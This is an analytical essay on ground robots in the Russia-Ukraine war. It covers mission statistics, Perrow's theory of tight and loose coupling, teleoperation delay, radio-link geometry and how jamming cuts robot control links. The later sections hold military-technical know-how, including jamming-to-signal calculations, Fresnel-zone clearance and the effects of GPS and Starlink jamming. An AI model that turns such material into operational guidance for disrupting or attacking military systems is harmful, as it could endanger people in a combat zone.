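# Ground Robots in Ukraine: How Terrain, Slow Tempo and Jamming Affect Coupling

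## Ground robots at the front and what coupling means

A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that moves on land. Ukraine and Russia both send them to the front, mostly to carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back, less often to lay or clear mines, and now and then to attack. Their use spread because ordinary vehicles could no longer survive there. FPV drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, find and hit almost anything that moves in the kill zone, a strip on both sides of the front. Kuzio (2026), in *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, puts its depth at 5 to 30 miles.

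The harm a ground robot's failure causes depends partly on coupling, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for how directly and quickly a change or failure in one part of a system forces a change in another. In a tightly coupled system a failure spreads before anyone can stop it, while a loosely coupled one leaves time and slack to recover. Ground robots seem loosely coupled because they are slow, cover short distances over ground that often stops them, and have operators fairly close by, but jamming complicates this. Jamming is the transmission of radio noise or false signals to block a robot's communications or satellite navigation. A robot that stops receiving commands must either halt or continue unsupervised.

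### An ordinary sortie

Large trucks bring ammunition, water, food, batteries and building materials to distribution points in the rear. From there, as Bidochko explains in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026), soldiers used to move the supplies by pickup, then by all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally on foot. Each transfer reduced the amount they could move and gave Russian reconnaissance a pattern to spot. Ground robots cover the end of this route, from the farthest point a conventional vehicle can reach at tolerable risk to the position itself.

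Crews usually load a robot with 200 to 300 kg, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). They prefer tracked models on bad ground, though wheeled ones are faster on better ground.

In late November 2025, Kyiv Post visited the ground-robot unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most experienced and best-financed formations in the Ukrainian army. A team at screens in a control centre steered a tracked robot along a muddy road beside a line of trees. In teleoperation like this, a person drives the robot continuously through a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries video back and commands out. The robot caught on something, and the operators could not tell from the video what it was. They spun the tracks and got it moving again.

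Marta Khlivnushko, who works in the brigade's operations centre, follows more than 25 video feeds from ground and air drones and helps the commander decide whether to send a robot or change its course. When a robot goes to fetch a casualty, a flying drone always checks the route ahead. FPV drones often fly cover, and sometimes a second ground robot goes too, carrying jammers to disrupt Russian FPV drones as they dive. The robot's operator may well know less about the danger than a colleague at another screen.

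The robot can drive right up to the entrance of almost any fighting position. Sofia Menichuk, who commands a casualty treatment point in the brigade, told the newspaper that this is probably its greatest advantage, because a pickup might have to stop dozens of metres short and leave soldiers to cross the gap in the open. The soldiers take their supplies or put a wounded comrade on the stretcher, and the robot drives back. An evacuation typically takes around three hours. Brigade workshops repair tracks, sensors and electronics between runs. Menichuk also described carefully planned missions that ended with the robot hit, stuck or broken, and abandoned.

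### How many missions, and of what kind

Ukrainian units log these sorties in DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, and the defence ministry publishes monthly totals. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) reports 2,931 missions for November 2025. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions for January 2026, rising every month to 25,143 in August. The ministry reported 31,398 for October, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026), which is about one completed mission every 85 seconds.

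The totals are good evidence that robots now do a great deal of work, but not of how often they fail, because only successful missions are logged. Bidochko recounts the case of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The first six robots sent to rescue him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him out alive after a journey of 64 kilometres. Under the logging rule Farrell describes, this would count as one mission. Nobody can therefore calculate from these totals how many robots were lost or how often a link dropped on the way.

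Units also have a reason to log whatever they can, since each successful mission earns them points to spend on equipment in a state-backed online marketplace. Part of the growth comes from more units using ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) counts 67 such units in November 2025 and 167 in March 2026. Dividing each month's mission total by its number of units gives roughly 44 missions per unit in November and 54 in March, so the average unit's use rose by about a quarter while the total tripled. Some of the added units may have used robots earlier and only started reporting later. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* cites the defence minister as saying that the number of reporting units rose from 117 to 230 in five months.

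It is also unclear which missions the totals cover. The ministry labels them logistics and evacuation, but Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Sends Ground Robots on 7,000 Frontline Missions in a Single Month*, described the January figure as combat and logistics missions. If the totals do include some attacks, the effect is small, because attacks are rare. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The manufacturer Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the Ukrainian army, gave a similar account in July but said combat missions were growing from month to month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from September 2026, puts the number of robot assault missions in the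 dozens.

Kuzio, writing in January 2026, puts logistics and evacuation at nearly 50 percent of use, which does not fit the other figures. His source is an article from September 2025, before the monthly count grew tenfold, and the most likely explanation is that supply runs have since come to far outnumber all other uses. Combat use has also grown, but from a much lower base. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine attacked with 28 armed robots and no infantry in early November 2026, and that Russian drones stopped them.

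Much less is known about Russia's ground robots, and the best numbers come from Ukraine, which is attacking them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) covers January to mid-September 2026. Monthly hits fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, then climbed to 511 in August. The ministry says these losses disrupt logistics, reconnaissance and assault. The hit counts don't show the size of the fleet, and they rise when Ukraine flies more drones as well as when Russia sends more robots. Still, several hundred hits a month are hard to reconcile with Kyiv Post's judgement, only weeks before that January, that Russian use was merely experimental.

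### Perrow's two dimensions and six tests

Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a new safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one alone, but the four interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen. In *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow calls such an event a system accident. He distinguishes it from the far more common preventable accident, in which a single component breaks.

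Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. Perrow lists indirect information as one sign of it. In the mud case, the operators knew the robot had stopped but had to guess why from a camera that did not show the cause. Planning an evacuation adds more parts. Menichuk counted half a dozen or more elements of the brigade, from drone crews to the hospital, that have to coordinate for one wounded soldier.

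The other property is coupling, and a system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or the reverse. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled. When a part gives way, engineers can see what is happening but cannot keep the failure from spreading to other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in unexpected ways, but someone can fill in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

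Perrow's table of the two properties contains six contrasts between tight and loose coupling, which serve as six tests.

| Test | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Open to change |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Slack | Little to spare in supplies, equipment or people | Something to spare |
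| Buffers | Only those that the designers built in | Others turn up by luck or improvisation |
| Substitutes | Few, and only those that the designers provided | Others turn up by luck or improvisation |

Supply runs can mostly tolerate delay, so in this respect they are loosely coupled. Water and ammunition are just as useful after operators spend ten minutes rocking a robot out of a rut, although the robot is easier to hit while it is stationary. Evacuating a casualty is more time-sensitive, but some delay is still possible, with the harm depending on the wound. Kuzio mentions a wounded soldier who waited three days for a robot and was then brought out.

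The order of steps is only partly flexible. A crew supplying two positions can presumably serve either one first. But in the 3rd Assault Brigade's evacuations, at least one sequence is fixed, with a flying drone checking the route before the ground robot drives it. If the flying drone is missing, the robot waits or goes without the check that the brigade relies on.

Whether there is an alternative to a ground robot depends on the cargo and the place. Supply runs often have one, since heavy aerial drones already carry almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions, according to Bidochko. Evacuations have fewer alternatives. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, Ukrainian commanders judged one route too heavily mined and too exposed for any conventional vehicle, and sent a robot. Sending a stretcher party over the same ground would not have been a realistic alternative.

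The rescuers of the trapped soldier had slack because they could lose six robots and send a seventh. Slack is growing across the army, at least in equipment. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) reports contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly twice the total for 2025. The supplies soldiers still have when a delivery fails to arrive are also slack.

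Perrow's last two tests concern whether people can find new buffers and substitutes when things go wrong, or must rely on those the designers planned. Tightly coupled systems have plenty of the planned kind. For example, some evacuation robots carry the casualty in an armoured capsule, and Kuzio reports a case in which an FPV drone hit the robot and left the man inside unharmed. The capsule is a good buffer, but a designed one. The branches that soldiers lay over a robot to hide it are an improvised buffer, since they come from whatever is growing nearby.

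Nearly all the substitutes in a robot's control link are built in by its designers. Defence Leaders' *Ukraine Fields ‘Bizon-L’ UGV as Kyiv Pushes to Robotise Frontline Logistics* describes a Ukrainian supply and evacuation robot with six independent communication channels, including mobile internet, Wi-Fi and the Starlink satellite service. These make the robot harder to cut off, but by Perrow's test the link is still tightly coupled, because if all six channels fail, nobody can improvise a seventh on a machine several kilometres away. The robot as a whole is easier to replace. If it breaks down before it leaves, the crew can move its load to another robot, even if no engineer planned for that.

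### Three couplings

Perrow later narrowed his theory. When many computers mishandled the date in 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be loosely coupled to one another. How tightly a ground robot is coupled therefore depends on which connection one looks at. Three connections matter, and some can be tight while others are loose on the same day.

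The coupling between operator and robot concerns what happens to the robot when a command, the video feed or a wheel fails. The coupling was loose in the mud because the crew had time to try something else when a first attempt failed. It is much tighter when an FPV drone is already diving.

A robot and the unit that depends on it are tightly coupled if a failed delivery soon hurts the people waiting for it. LB.ua's *If there's a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 that concerns supply in general, not robots in particular. Soldiers of the 14th Separate Mechanised Brigade near Kupyansk had repeatedly gone without food and water. Constant Russian strikes on the crossings over the Oskil River had made deliveries difficult, and the General Staff said that the brigade's command had hidden the situation. Hunger sets in slowly, so a shortage that builds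 up over days is loosely coupled to the failure that caused it. This left time to respond, but the concealment wasted it, since slack helps only if people learn that they need it.

The opposing forces are also coupled, because one side's action or malfunction forces the other to respond. A robot's slowness can be useful here. Defense One (2026) quotes the 3rd Assault Brigade's account of an attack, dated by Kuzio to July 2025, that used robots and no infantry. The dugout was already in ruins and the next robot was on its way when the Russian soldiers inside announced their surrender. Aerial drones then guided the survivors to Ukrainian lines. The interval between robots gave the soldiers time to surrender and the Ukrainians time to notice and hold off. Two armed machines that fired in response to each other's movements, with no person involved, would leave no such interval.

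### Why unsupervised does not mean tightly coupled

Robots differ in how much of the work they do themselves. Under teleoperation, a person steers the whole way. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task, such as following a route, while a person watches and can step in. In unsupervised operation, the robot acts while no person can watch or step in, either because someone chose that or because the link is gone. The level of autonomy is different from coupling, which describes how fast a failure spreads and what could absorb it. Without an operator, there is one less way to stop a failure, but there may be other ways, and there may be no spreading failure to stop.

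During the Pokrovsk evacuation, a Bizon robot covered about 12 kilometres in each direction over 12 hours. An FPV drone hit it, and it briefly lost communications. Nobody could supervise it during that gap, but nothing worse followed. Contact returned, and the wounded soldier survived. A longer loss of contact would have mattered less for a robot carrying only water, since the likely result would have been a late delivery or a lost machine.

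Three Mile Island is the reverse case. Operators were in the control room throughout and followed their training. But their instruments, though correct, were misleading, and the response made things worse. More than half of the core melted. On a smaller scale, an operator at the front with a perfect video link may watch an FPV drone come in and have no time to respond, so even complete supervision is useless at that moment.

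Jamming can take away supervision of a robot, but whether it also tightens the coupling depends on what the robot does next, what it carries, and how long the people at either end can wait.

### Can anyone say how tight is tight?

Critics have complained for years that Perrow's terms are too loose. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues list narrow definitions and ambiguity about key concepts among the limitations of both Perrow's theory and its main rival, the work on "high reliability organizations" that seem to run hazardous operations with few accidents. Three of the same researchers, Dulac, Marais and Leveson, give an example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They report that the rival school cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as evidence against Perrow, on the grounds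 that both are safe despite being complex and tightly coupled. They reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow's own view is milder. He says separation rules and narrow routes decoupled the system "somewhat". Specialists have studied air traffic control for decades and still disagree about how to classify it, so any verdict on a three-year-old robot fleet should be treated with some caution.

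The sources also disagree on how coupling and complexity relate. Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, while Perrow classifies a dam as tightly coupled but simple. The six tests also overlap. A spare robot could count as slack, a buffer or a substitute, so a careless analyst could count it three times.

Perrow points to 1999 work by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and found support for the theory. But a plant stays in place, and its pipes and valves can be counted. The public evidence on ground robots consists of totals of successful missions, a few visits by reporters and some well-told rescues, which is not enough to measure coupling reliably.

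The evidence does support a narrower judgement, made for one kind of mission and one of the three couplings at a time. Perrow's chart has a single entry for "military adventures", which is too coarse to use here. Asking the six questions of each mission and coupling separately gives answers that a reader can check and dispute one by one. The answers can't be added into a score, because the theory has no rule for weighing a missing substitute against a possible delay. They can still distinguish between missions that use the same robot. Taking water to a position that has two days' supply left is loosely coupled on nearly every test. If the same robot goes down the same track to collect a bleeding soldier, the danger of delay may be enough on its own to make the coupling tight.

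## How operators steer a robot they cannot see

A ground robot's driver usually sits kilometres away and steers from a screen, though software is starting to do some of the driving. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that followed a pre-scanned route for almost 20 kilometres while its crew watched for mines and drones. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a similar run, based on the manufacturer's account. Most ground robots still need a constant control link, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), so a driver's chance to correct a mistake depends on what the link transmits and how long the delay is.

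### From the camera to the tracks

A camera on the robot films the scene, and an encoder compresses the video because few links at the front could carry it raw. The control link takes it to the operator's computer, which holds each frame briefly to smooth out uneven arrival, then decodes and displays it. The operator looks, decides and moves a stick. The command travels back over the link, and a controller on the robot converts it into power for the motors that turn the tracks.

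Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, write this loop as two equations:

u(t) = π(I(t − τv))

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), u(t − τc))

Here I is the camera image, π is the driver's way of turning an image into a command, u is the command, x is the vehicle's position and motion, and f is the physics that moves it. The video arrives τv late and the command τc late. When a command takes effect, the image the driver was responding to is therefore τv + τc old, plus the time the driver took to think.

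Measuring only the video delay underestimates the delay in the full control loop. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) makes this point by separating the camera-to-screen delay from the command-to-actuator delay. In a trial with a real vehicle, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the steering could lag the driver's input by up to 750 milliseconds, largely because of the vehicle's own steering system, which a faster network would not have sped up. The researchers considered teleoperated driving with this setup safe only below 20 km/h.

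The camera can also fail because it gets dirty. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes a winter evacuation in which one robot carried three wounded soldiers. On the way, they wiped mud and ice off its camera and watched the sky for Russian drones. In Perrow's terms, the soldiers were an improvised substitute that a robot carrying only ammunition doesn't have.

### How far a robot travels blind

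A robot moving at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres a second, so with half a second of delay it travels 1.4 metres before the driver's response to an obstacle takes effect.

*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study of several of the more capable Ukrainian units by the British think tank RUSI, reports that a much longer video lag of two seconds does not unduly affect a ground robot moving at 12 to 15 km/h. An FPV pilot with the same lag would probably crash. The robot travels 7 to 8 metres in two seconds. The claim may hold on a straight, empty track, but it is hard to believe next to a ditch unless the driver slows down.

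In experiments on remote driving, performance drops at much shorter delays. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had volunteers steer a simulated robot by joystick with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Participants were deliberately driving more slowly to keep control. Past 400 milliseconds they slowed no further, and the researchers suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum delay. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the study had only ten participants, mostly in their early twenties.

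Khalil and Kwon simulated a car driving at 30 km/h, using lane-keeping software instead of a human driver so that the driver's reactions would be the same in every run. As the video delay grew from 150 to 225 milliseconds, the share of runs that completed the route fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent. The steering corrections arrived after the error had changed, so the car swung from side to side. Adding delay to the commands made it fail sooner.

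Driving slowly shortens the distance a robot travels during a delay, but a side slope and a narrow lane can evidently cancel much of that benefit. A vehicle at 30 km/h covers 1.9 metres in 225 milliseconds, and a robot at 10 km/h takes three times as long, about two-thirds of a second, to cover the same distance. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a test with a real vehicle in which an operator without software assistance changed lanes on a road banked by five degrees. The vehicle was moving at only 1.2 metres a second and travelled just 0.6 metres during the half-second delay, yet the operator put a wheel over the lane border.

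RUSI's two-second figure is compatible with these results because a ground robot can stop and wait, which a drone mostly can't do. A driver with a two-second delay might advance five metres at 10 km/h and then wait for the picture to catch up. Each step would take 3.8 seconds, for an average speed of just under 5 km/h. Pultarova reports in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* that robots at 10 km/h already need up to two hours to cross a 20-kilometre zone exposed to FPV drones. Driving in steps would raise that to more than four hours. Delay therefore lengthens a ground robot's exposure to drones more than it causes collisions.

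A variable delay makes driving harder than its average length suggests. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work showing that drivers cope better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones, presumably because they can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering early.

CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes an extreme case. Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, navigated for another unit whose robot had only a Starlink connection. The robot was carrying a casualty across 1.7 kilometres of the kill zone, and the connection dropped every five metres, or about 340 times. The trip took two and a half hours, about 26 seconds for every five metres. Steady driving at 10 km/h would have taken about ten minutes. The casualty got through, which Eugene attributed to luck. He estimated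 that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

### Judging depth from flat pictures

Even when video arrives promptly, it leaves out much of what a driver on board would see or feel. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, gives an example in an account for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. In Afghanistan in 2013, he spent nearly forty minutes inching a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. The robot had four cameras, but none clearly showed the ground just ahead of its tracks. Every few metres he stopped and switched between the four grainy feeds to work out the shape of the ground, while the rest of his team sat exposed. They could get an overall view only by raising a camera on a mast above their armoured vehicle.

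Rivero's robot was an older model, but the 3rd Assault Brigade's operators had the same trouble in the mud, when their video did not show what the robot had caught on. Ukrainian crews improve on the mast by using a drone. The 92nd Brigade's drivers follow video from a nearby Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter, and navigate by trees, towers and roads because Russian jamming often knocks out GPS. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an armed robot, with a drone overhead passing enemy positions to the robot's distant operator.

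An aerial view shows the driver where the road goes and what is moving near it, but is less good at showing how deep a rut is. It also makes the ground robot depend on an aircraft with its own battery, radio link and pilot. If the Mavic leaves while GPS is out, the driver loses both the lookout and the navigation aid. This is a small example of the hidden connections that Perrow called interactive complexity.

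### Ways to carry the signal

Frontline units increasingly use several links at once. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that they were experimenting with combinations of Starlink, mobile networks and Wi-Fi mesh (radio nodes that pass traffic from one to the next). The 92nd Brigade's delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches to whichever is best. Crews and manufacturers often give ranges but rarely delays, so most of the delay and bandwidth entries below describe how a link works rather than measurements at the front.

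| Link | Range | Delay | Bandwidth | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | A couple of kilometres between ground antennas (Pultarova) | Short, with a single hop | Falls as the signal weakens | Ground or buildings block the path |
| Starlink | No limit on the distance to the operator | Little from distance, more from the network | As little as 10 megabits per second per robot (Pultarova) | Tree cover, rain, vibration or loss of GPS breaks the connection |
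| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | Negligible in the cable | High | The cable breaks |
| Mobile network | The coverage of working masts | Varies with traffic | Varies with traffic and signal | The robot leaves coverage |
| Ground mesh | Typically about 7 km in the 92nd Brigade (CEPA) | Grows with each hop | Shared among the nodes | A node on the only path fails |
| Aerial relay | 30 km (CEPA) to more than 40 km (Pultarova) | One extra hop | That of the radio it carries | The aircraft lands or gets shot down |

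Starlink's satellites fly about 550 kilometres up, so a radio signal travels up and back in less than four milliseconds, but Starlink's weakness is bandwidth. When many terminals share a satellite's capacity, each robot has less for its video, the encoder discards more detail, and the driver slows down. Andriy Dovbenko, who heads a Ukrainian technology network, told Pultarova that this limits robots to about 10 km/h and that he wants at least 20. RUSI's figure of 12 to 15 km/h suggests that the limit varies from place to place.

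A Starlink terminal points at the sky, so a low hill between the robot and its operator does not block the connection, but trees can. According to RUSI, robots on supply runs pull into cover when a drone spots them, and a robot that hides in a tree line may lose its connection.

Jammers cannot block a fibre-optic cable, but the robot can go only as far as the cable reaches. Even so, a 2025 Small Wars Journal article suggests that simply attaching fibre may work better in practice than networks with many relays and satellite links, which many units already cannot afford.

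Each link has a different delay, so a driver whose robot switches from mesh to satellite in the middle of a bend may not have time to get used to the new lag, though this is still much better than having no picture.

The link looked tightly coupled by Perrow's test for substitutes, because a robot's designers fix the number of channels it carries. The 92nd Brigade's practice suggests the coupling is somewhat looser. Its engineers take about a week to adapt each delivered robot and write their own control software. They sometimes send out a second robot, the "bicycle penetrator", that carries Starlink or mesh nodes forward as a relay. Ukraine's bomber drones also place communications relays, according to RUSI. If a stranded robot's radio still works, its crew may be able to reconnect it by moving a relay closer.

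### Why a low antenna loses contact

Direct radio fails sooner for a ground robot than for an aircraft, and the reason is mostly geometry. The Earth's curvature sets an outer limit, the radio horizon. For antennas at heights h1 and h2 in metres, over smooth ground and in a normal atmosphere, it lies at about

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2) km

If a robot's antenna is half a metre above the ground and its operator's mast is five metres tall, their radio horizon is 4.12 × (√0.5 + √5), or about 12 kilometres. A distance of five kilometres between them therefore seems well within the horizon.

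But radio waves do not keep to a thin line between the antennas. They need a cigar-shaped region around it, called the first Fresnel zone, and anything solid inside that region weakens the signal. The zone is widest halfway along, where its radius is about

r ≈ 17.3√(d/4f) m

with the distance d in kilometres and the frequency f in gigahertz. At five kilometres and 2.4 GHz, a common frequency for Wi-Fi and drone radios, r comes to 12.5 metres. Engineers usually try to keep at least 60 percent of the radius free, which is 7.5 metres. The straight line from the robot to the mast passes only 2.75 metres above flat ground at its midpoint, and the curve of the Earth takes off nearly another 0.4. So the beam has less than three metres where it needs seven and a half, before anyone adds a bush or a ruined house.

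With these two antennas, the middle of the path has enough clearance only when the link is no longer than about 700 metres. A longer link can still work, but it is weaker, so the picture breaks up earlier and a jammer needs less power to drown it out. This fits the range of a couple of kilometres that Burukin, whose team builds relays, gave Pultarova for radio between two points on the ground. Tripling the mast's height to 15 metres raises the midpoint of the beam to 7.75 metres, but the benefit is limited because the robot's end still skims the ground. An aircraft at 50 metres, linked to the original five-metre mast, has about 27 metres of clearance halfway.

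Burukin's team puts a repeater on a tethered drone 150 metres up. From that height, the robot's antenna stays above the horizon out to about 53 kilometres. When the robot is five kilometres away, the midpoint of the beam is 75 metres above the ground, ten times the clearance it needs. Burukin says the relay extends the range to more than 40 kilometres, which is possible over bare, flat ground according to the formulas.

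Trees reduce that figure. When the relay is 40 kilometres away, its signal reaches the robot at such a shallow angle that a row of ten-metre trees up to about 5.5 kilometres from the robot can block it, partly because of the Earth's curvature. With the relay five kilometres away, the trees have to be within about 320 metres of the robot to block the signal, and with the relay one kilometre away, within about 65 metres. Crews in wooded country therefore have good reason to fly the relay close to the robot, but that may also take it closer to the enemy. Kyrylo Mykhailov, a military analyst quoted by The Insider, warns that relying on aerial relays exposes the control link to interceptor drones.

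A ground mesh avoids that risk by using shorter hops, since a hop a quarter as long needs only half the clearance. The Ukrainian company Bravo Dynamics sells a mesh for ground robots, the Phantom 3.0, which the company says needs no aerial relay (Khomenko, in *Ukraine Unveils New Battlefield Internet That Keeps Ground Robots Online*). A person or another robot has to put the nodes in place.

Russia ran into the problem early, when it tested the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, in Syria in the mid-2010s. Press reports in 2018 described operators repeatedly losing control of it, with a usable range of only a few hundred metres among buildings. According to The Insider, that experience helped shape later models such as the tracked Kuryer. Many Russian units then used Starlink, which avoided the need for line of sight to the robot, until a block on unregistered terminals in February 2026 forced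 most of them back to radio. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone development centre, has acknowledged that robots then regularly lost their signal in any low-lying ground. Rivero's team had the same problem in Afghanistan, where missions failed most often because the robot lost line of sight behind buildings and in ditches. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

### Who drives, and from how far away

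Operating one robot takes several people. On the 92nd Brigade's supply run, Vitalik drove and Serhii sat beside him as co-pilot and navigator. Ruslan took the robot forward in a van and carried a shotgun for defence against drones. Someone also had to fly the Mavic whose video the crew navigated by. One delivery therefore probably took four people, not counting the commander or the engineers. Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026) also lists communications specialists, repair crews, route scouts and planners, and concludes that ground robots change the kind of manpower a unit needs but do not reduce the need for it.

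Some of these people support many robots. According to Rivero, the workshop in a brigade's unmanned systems battalion has ten to twelve people. Attacks can take more operators than deliveries. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which three aerial drones and two robots with machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad.

A larger crew gives the driver some slack, since a navigator can study the map or the drone video while the driver watches the track. But more people then have to talk to each other before anyone reacts.

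Some operators work far from their robots. RUSI found robots waiting two to five kilometres behind the forward positions with a dug-in maintenance team, while the drivers worked remotely from the brigade's rear. Eugene's rule in the 92nd is never to send people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job. A mesh network with a range of seven kilometres keeps the driver fairly near, but a small aircraft carrying a transmitter extends the range to 30 kilometres. With Starlink, a driver could in principle sit in another city.

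RUSI and CEPA nevertheless both describe crews working in their brigade's own area. One likely reason is that other people have to load the robot, take it forward and repair it afterwards, and it helps if the driver can talk to them.

A driver three kilometres from a stranded robot is hardly better placed to recover it than one 300 kilometres away, because neither can walk into the kill zone to free a jammed track. Another machine within reach can help. When one of the 92nd's robots shut down near the front with its load, together weighing about 270 kilograms, the crew sent a robot with a welded-on hook, which they call Mr. Hook. The driver needed several attempts to catch the stranded machine, but both robots came back.

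Without Starlink, some Russian operators have to stay with the robot to control it, according to The Insider. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports crews steering from handheld consoles. Staying close shortens the radio path and lets the operator see the ruts directly. It also puts the operator within reach of the same FPV drones as the robot, so one strike can take out both the robot and the person who might have recovered it.

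## Jamming and what a robot does when its link fails

A hill blocks a robot's signal in the same place every time, so crews can learn to drive around it or put a relay on top, but a jammer can move, change frequency or start up halfway through a mission. The driver may see only a frozen picture, which could equally mean a hill, a jammer, a snapped cable or a broken-down robot.

### How a jammer drowns a signal

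A radio receiver has to pick its signal out of everything else that arrives on the same frequency. In open space, the power of a transmission falls with the square of the distance. With similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is therefore

J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

Here Pj and Ps are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the wanted transmitter, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver. Suppose an operator five kilometres behind the robot sends commands at one watt, and a ten-watt jammer is five kilometres ahead of it. The jamming then reaches the robot ten times as strong as the commands. Near the ground, signals fade faster with distance than in this formula, which favours the closer or higher transmitter.

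Jamming affects video and commands differently because they travel in opposite directions and carry very different amounts of data. The operator's receiver, which picks up the video, is ten kilometres from the jammer, and the jamming there is only 2.5 times as strong as a one-watt signal from the robot. Shannon's formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), gives the most data a noisy channel can carry. For a 10-megahertz channel, the limit is about 4.9 megabits a second for the video and 1.4 for the commands. Fifty 20-byte commands a second need only 0.008 megabits a second. Clear video needs several megabits a second, and real radios fall well short of the limit, so in this example the driver loses the picture first and may still be able to tell the robot to stop.

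Stronger jamming can completely block a robot's connection to its control station, as it could in tests with the ground robot VIGILANT cited in *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026).

Satellite navigation is easier to jam than either channel. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint on the ground that even a weak jammer can drown them out over a wide area. A transmitter can also send false signals that give the robot the wrong position. A teleoperated robot can manage without GPS as long as its driver sees landmarks, but Starlink terminals use GPS to locate themselves and find their satellites. Heavy GPS jamming can therefore cut the link entirely, as Eugene of the 92nd Assault Brigade told CEPA. The crew then loses both navigation and communication, which it might have counted on as a separate safeguard.

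Since mid-2026, Russia has also jammed Starlink's own frequencies with dedicated systems, including one that Bidochko calls Volna Kupol Garant. Russia is targeting aerial drones that operate far behind the front, but ground robots that use the same satellites also lose contact.

### Jamming from one's own side

Ukrainian robots also operate near Ukraine's own jammers. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) lists anti-drone rifles, backpacks, field sets, vehicle-mounted systems and fixed stations. A device that blocks a commercial quadcopter's radio can also block a robot on the same frequencies. Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute, cites both this "electronic fratricide" and Russian jamming as reasons Ukrainian operators struggle to keep their links.

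A friendly jammer is often much closer to the robot than the enemy's. In some of the 3rd Assault Brigade's evacuations, a second robot carries jammers to protect the first. If that jammer transmits one watt from 50 metres away, its signal at the escorted robot is 10,000 times as strong as one-watt commands sent from five kilometres away. The jamming and the robot's video reach the operator at about the same strength, so the driver might still see video briefly after the robot stops responding. Many digital links need replies in both directions, so on those the video would soon stop too.

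Crews presumably avoid this by putting the robot on a frequency that the jammer does not cover. That works until a nearby soldier hears an FPV drone and switches on a backpack jammer that covers the robot's frequency. If the crew recognises the cause, it can restore the link by asking the soldier to turn off the jammer, but that may let the drone through. The crew and the soldier may have only seconds to choose between controlling the robot and blocking the drone.

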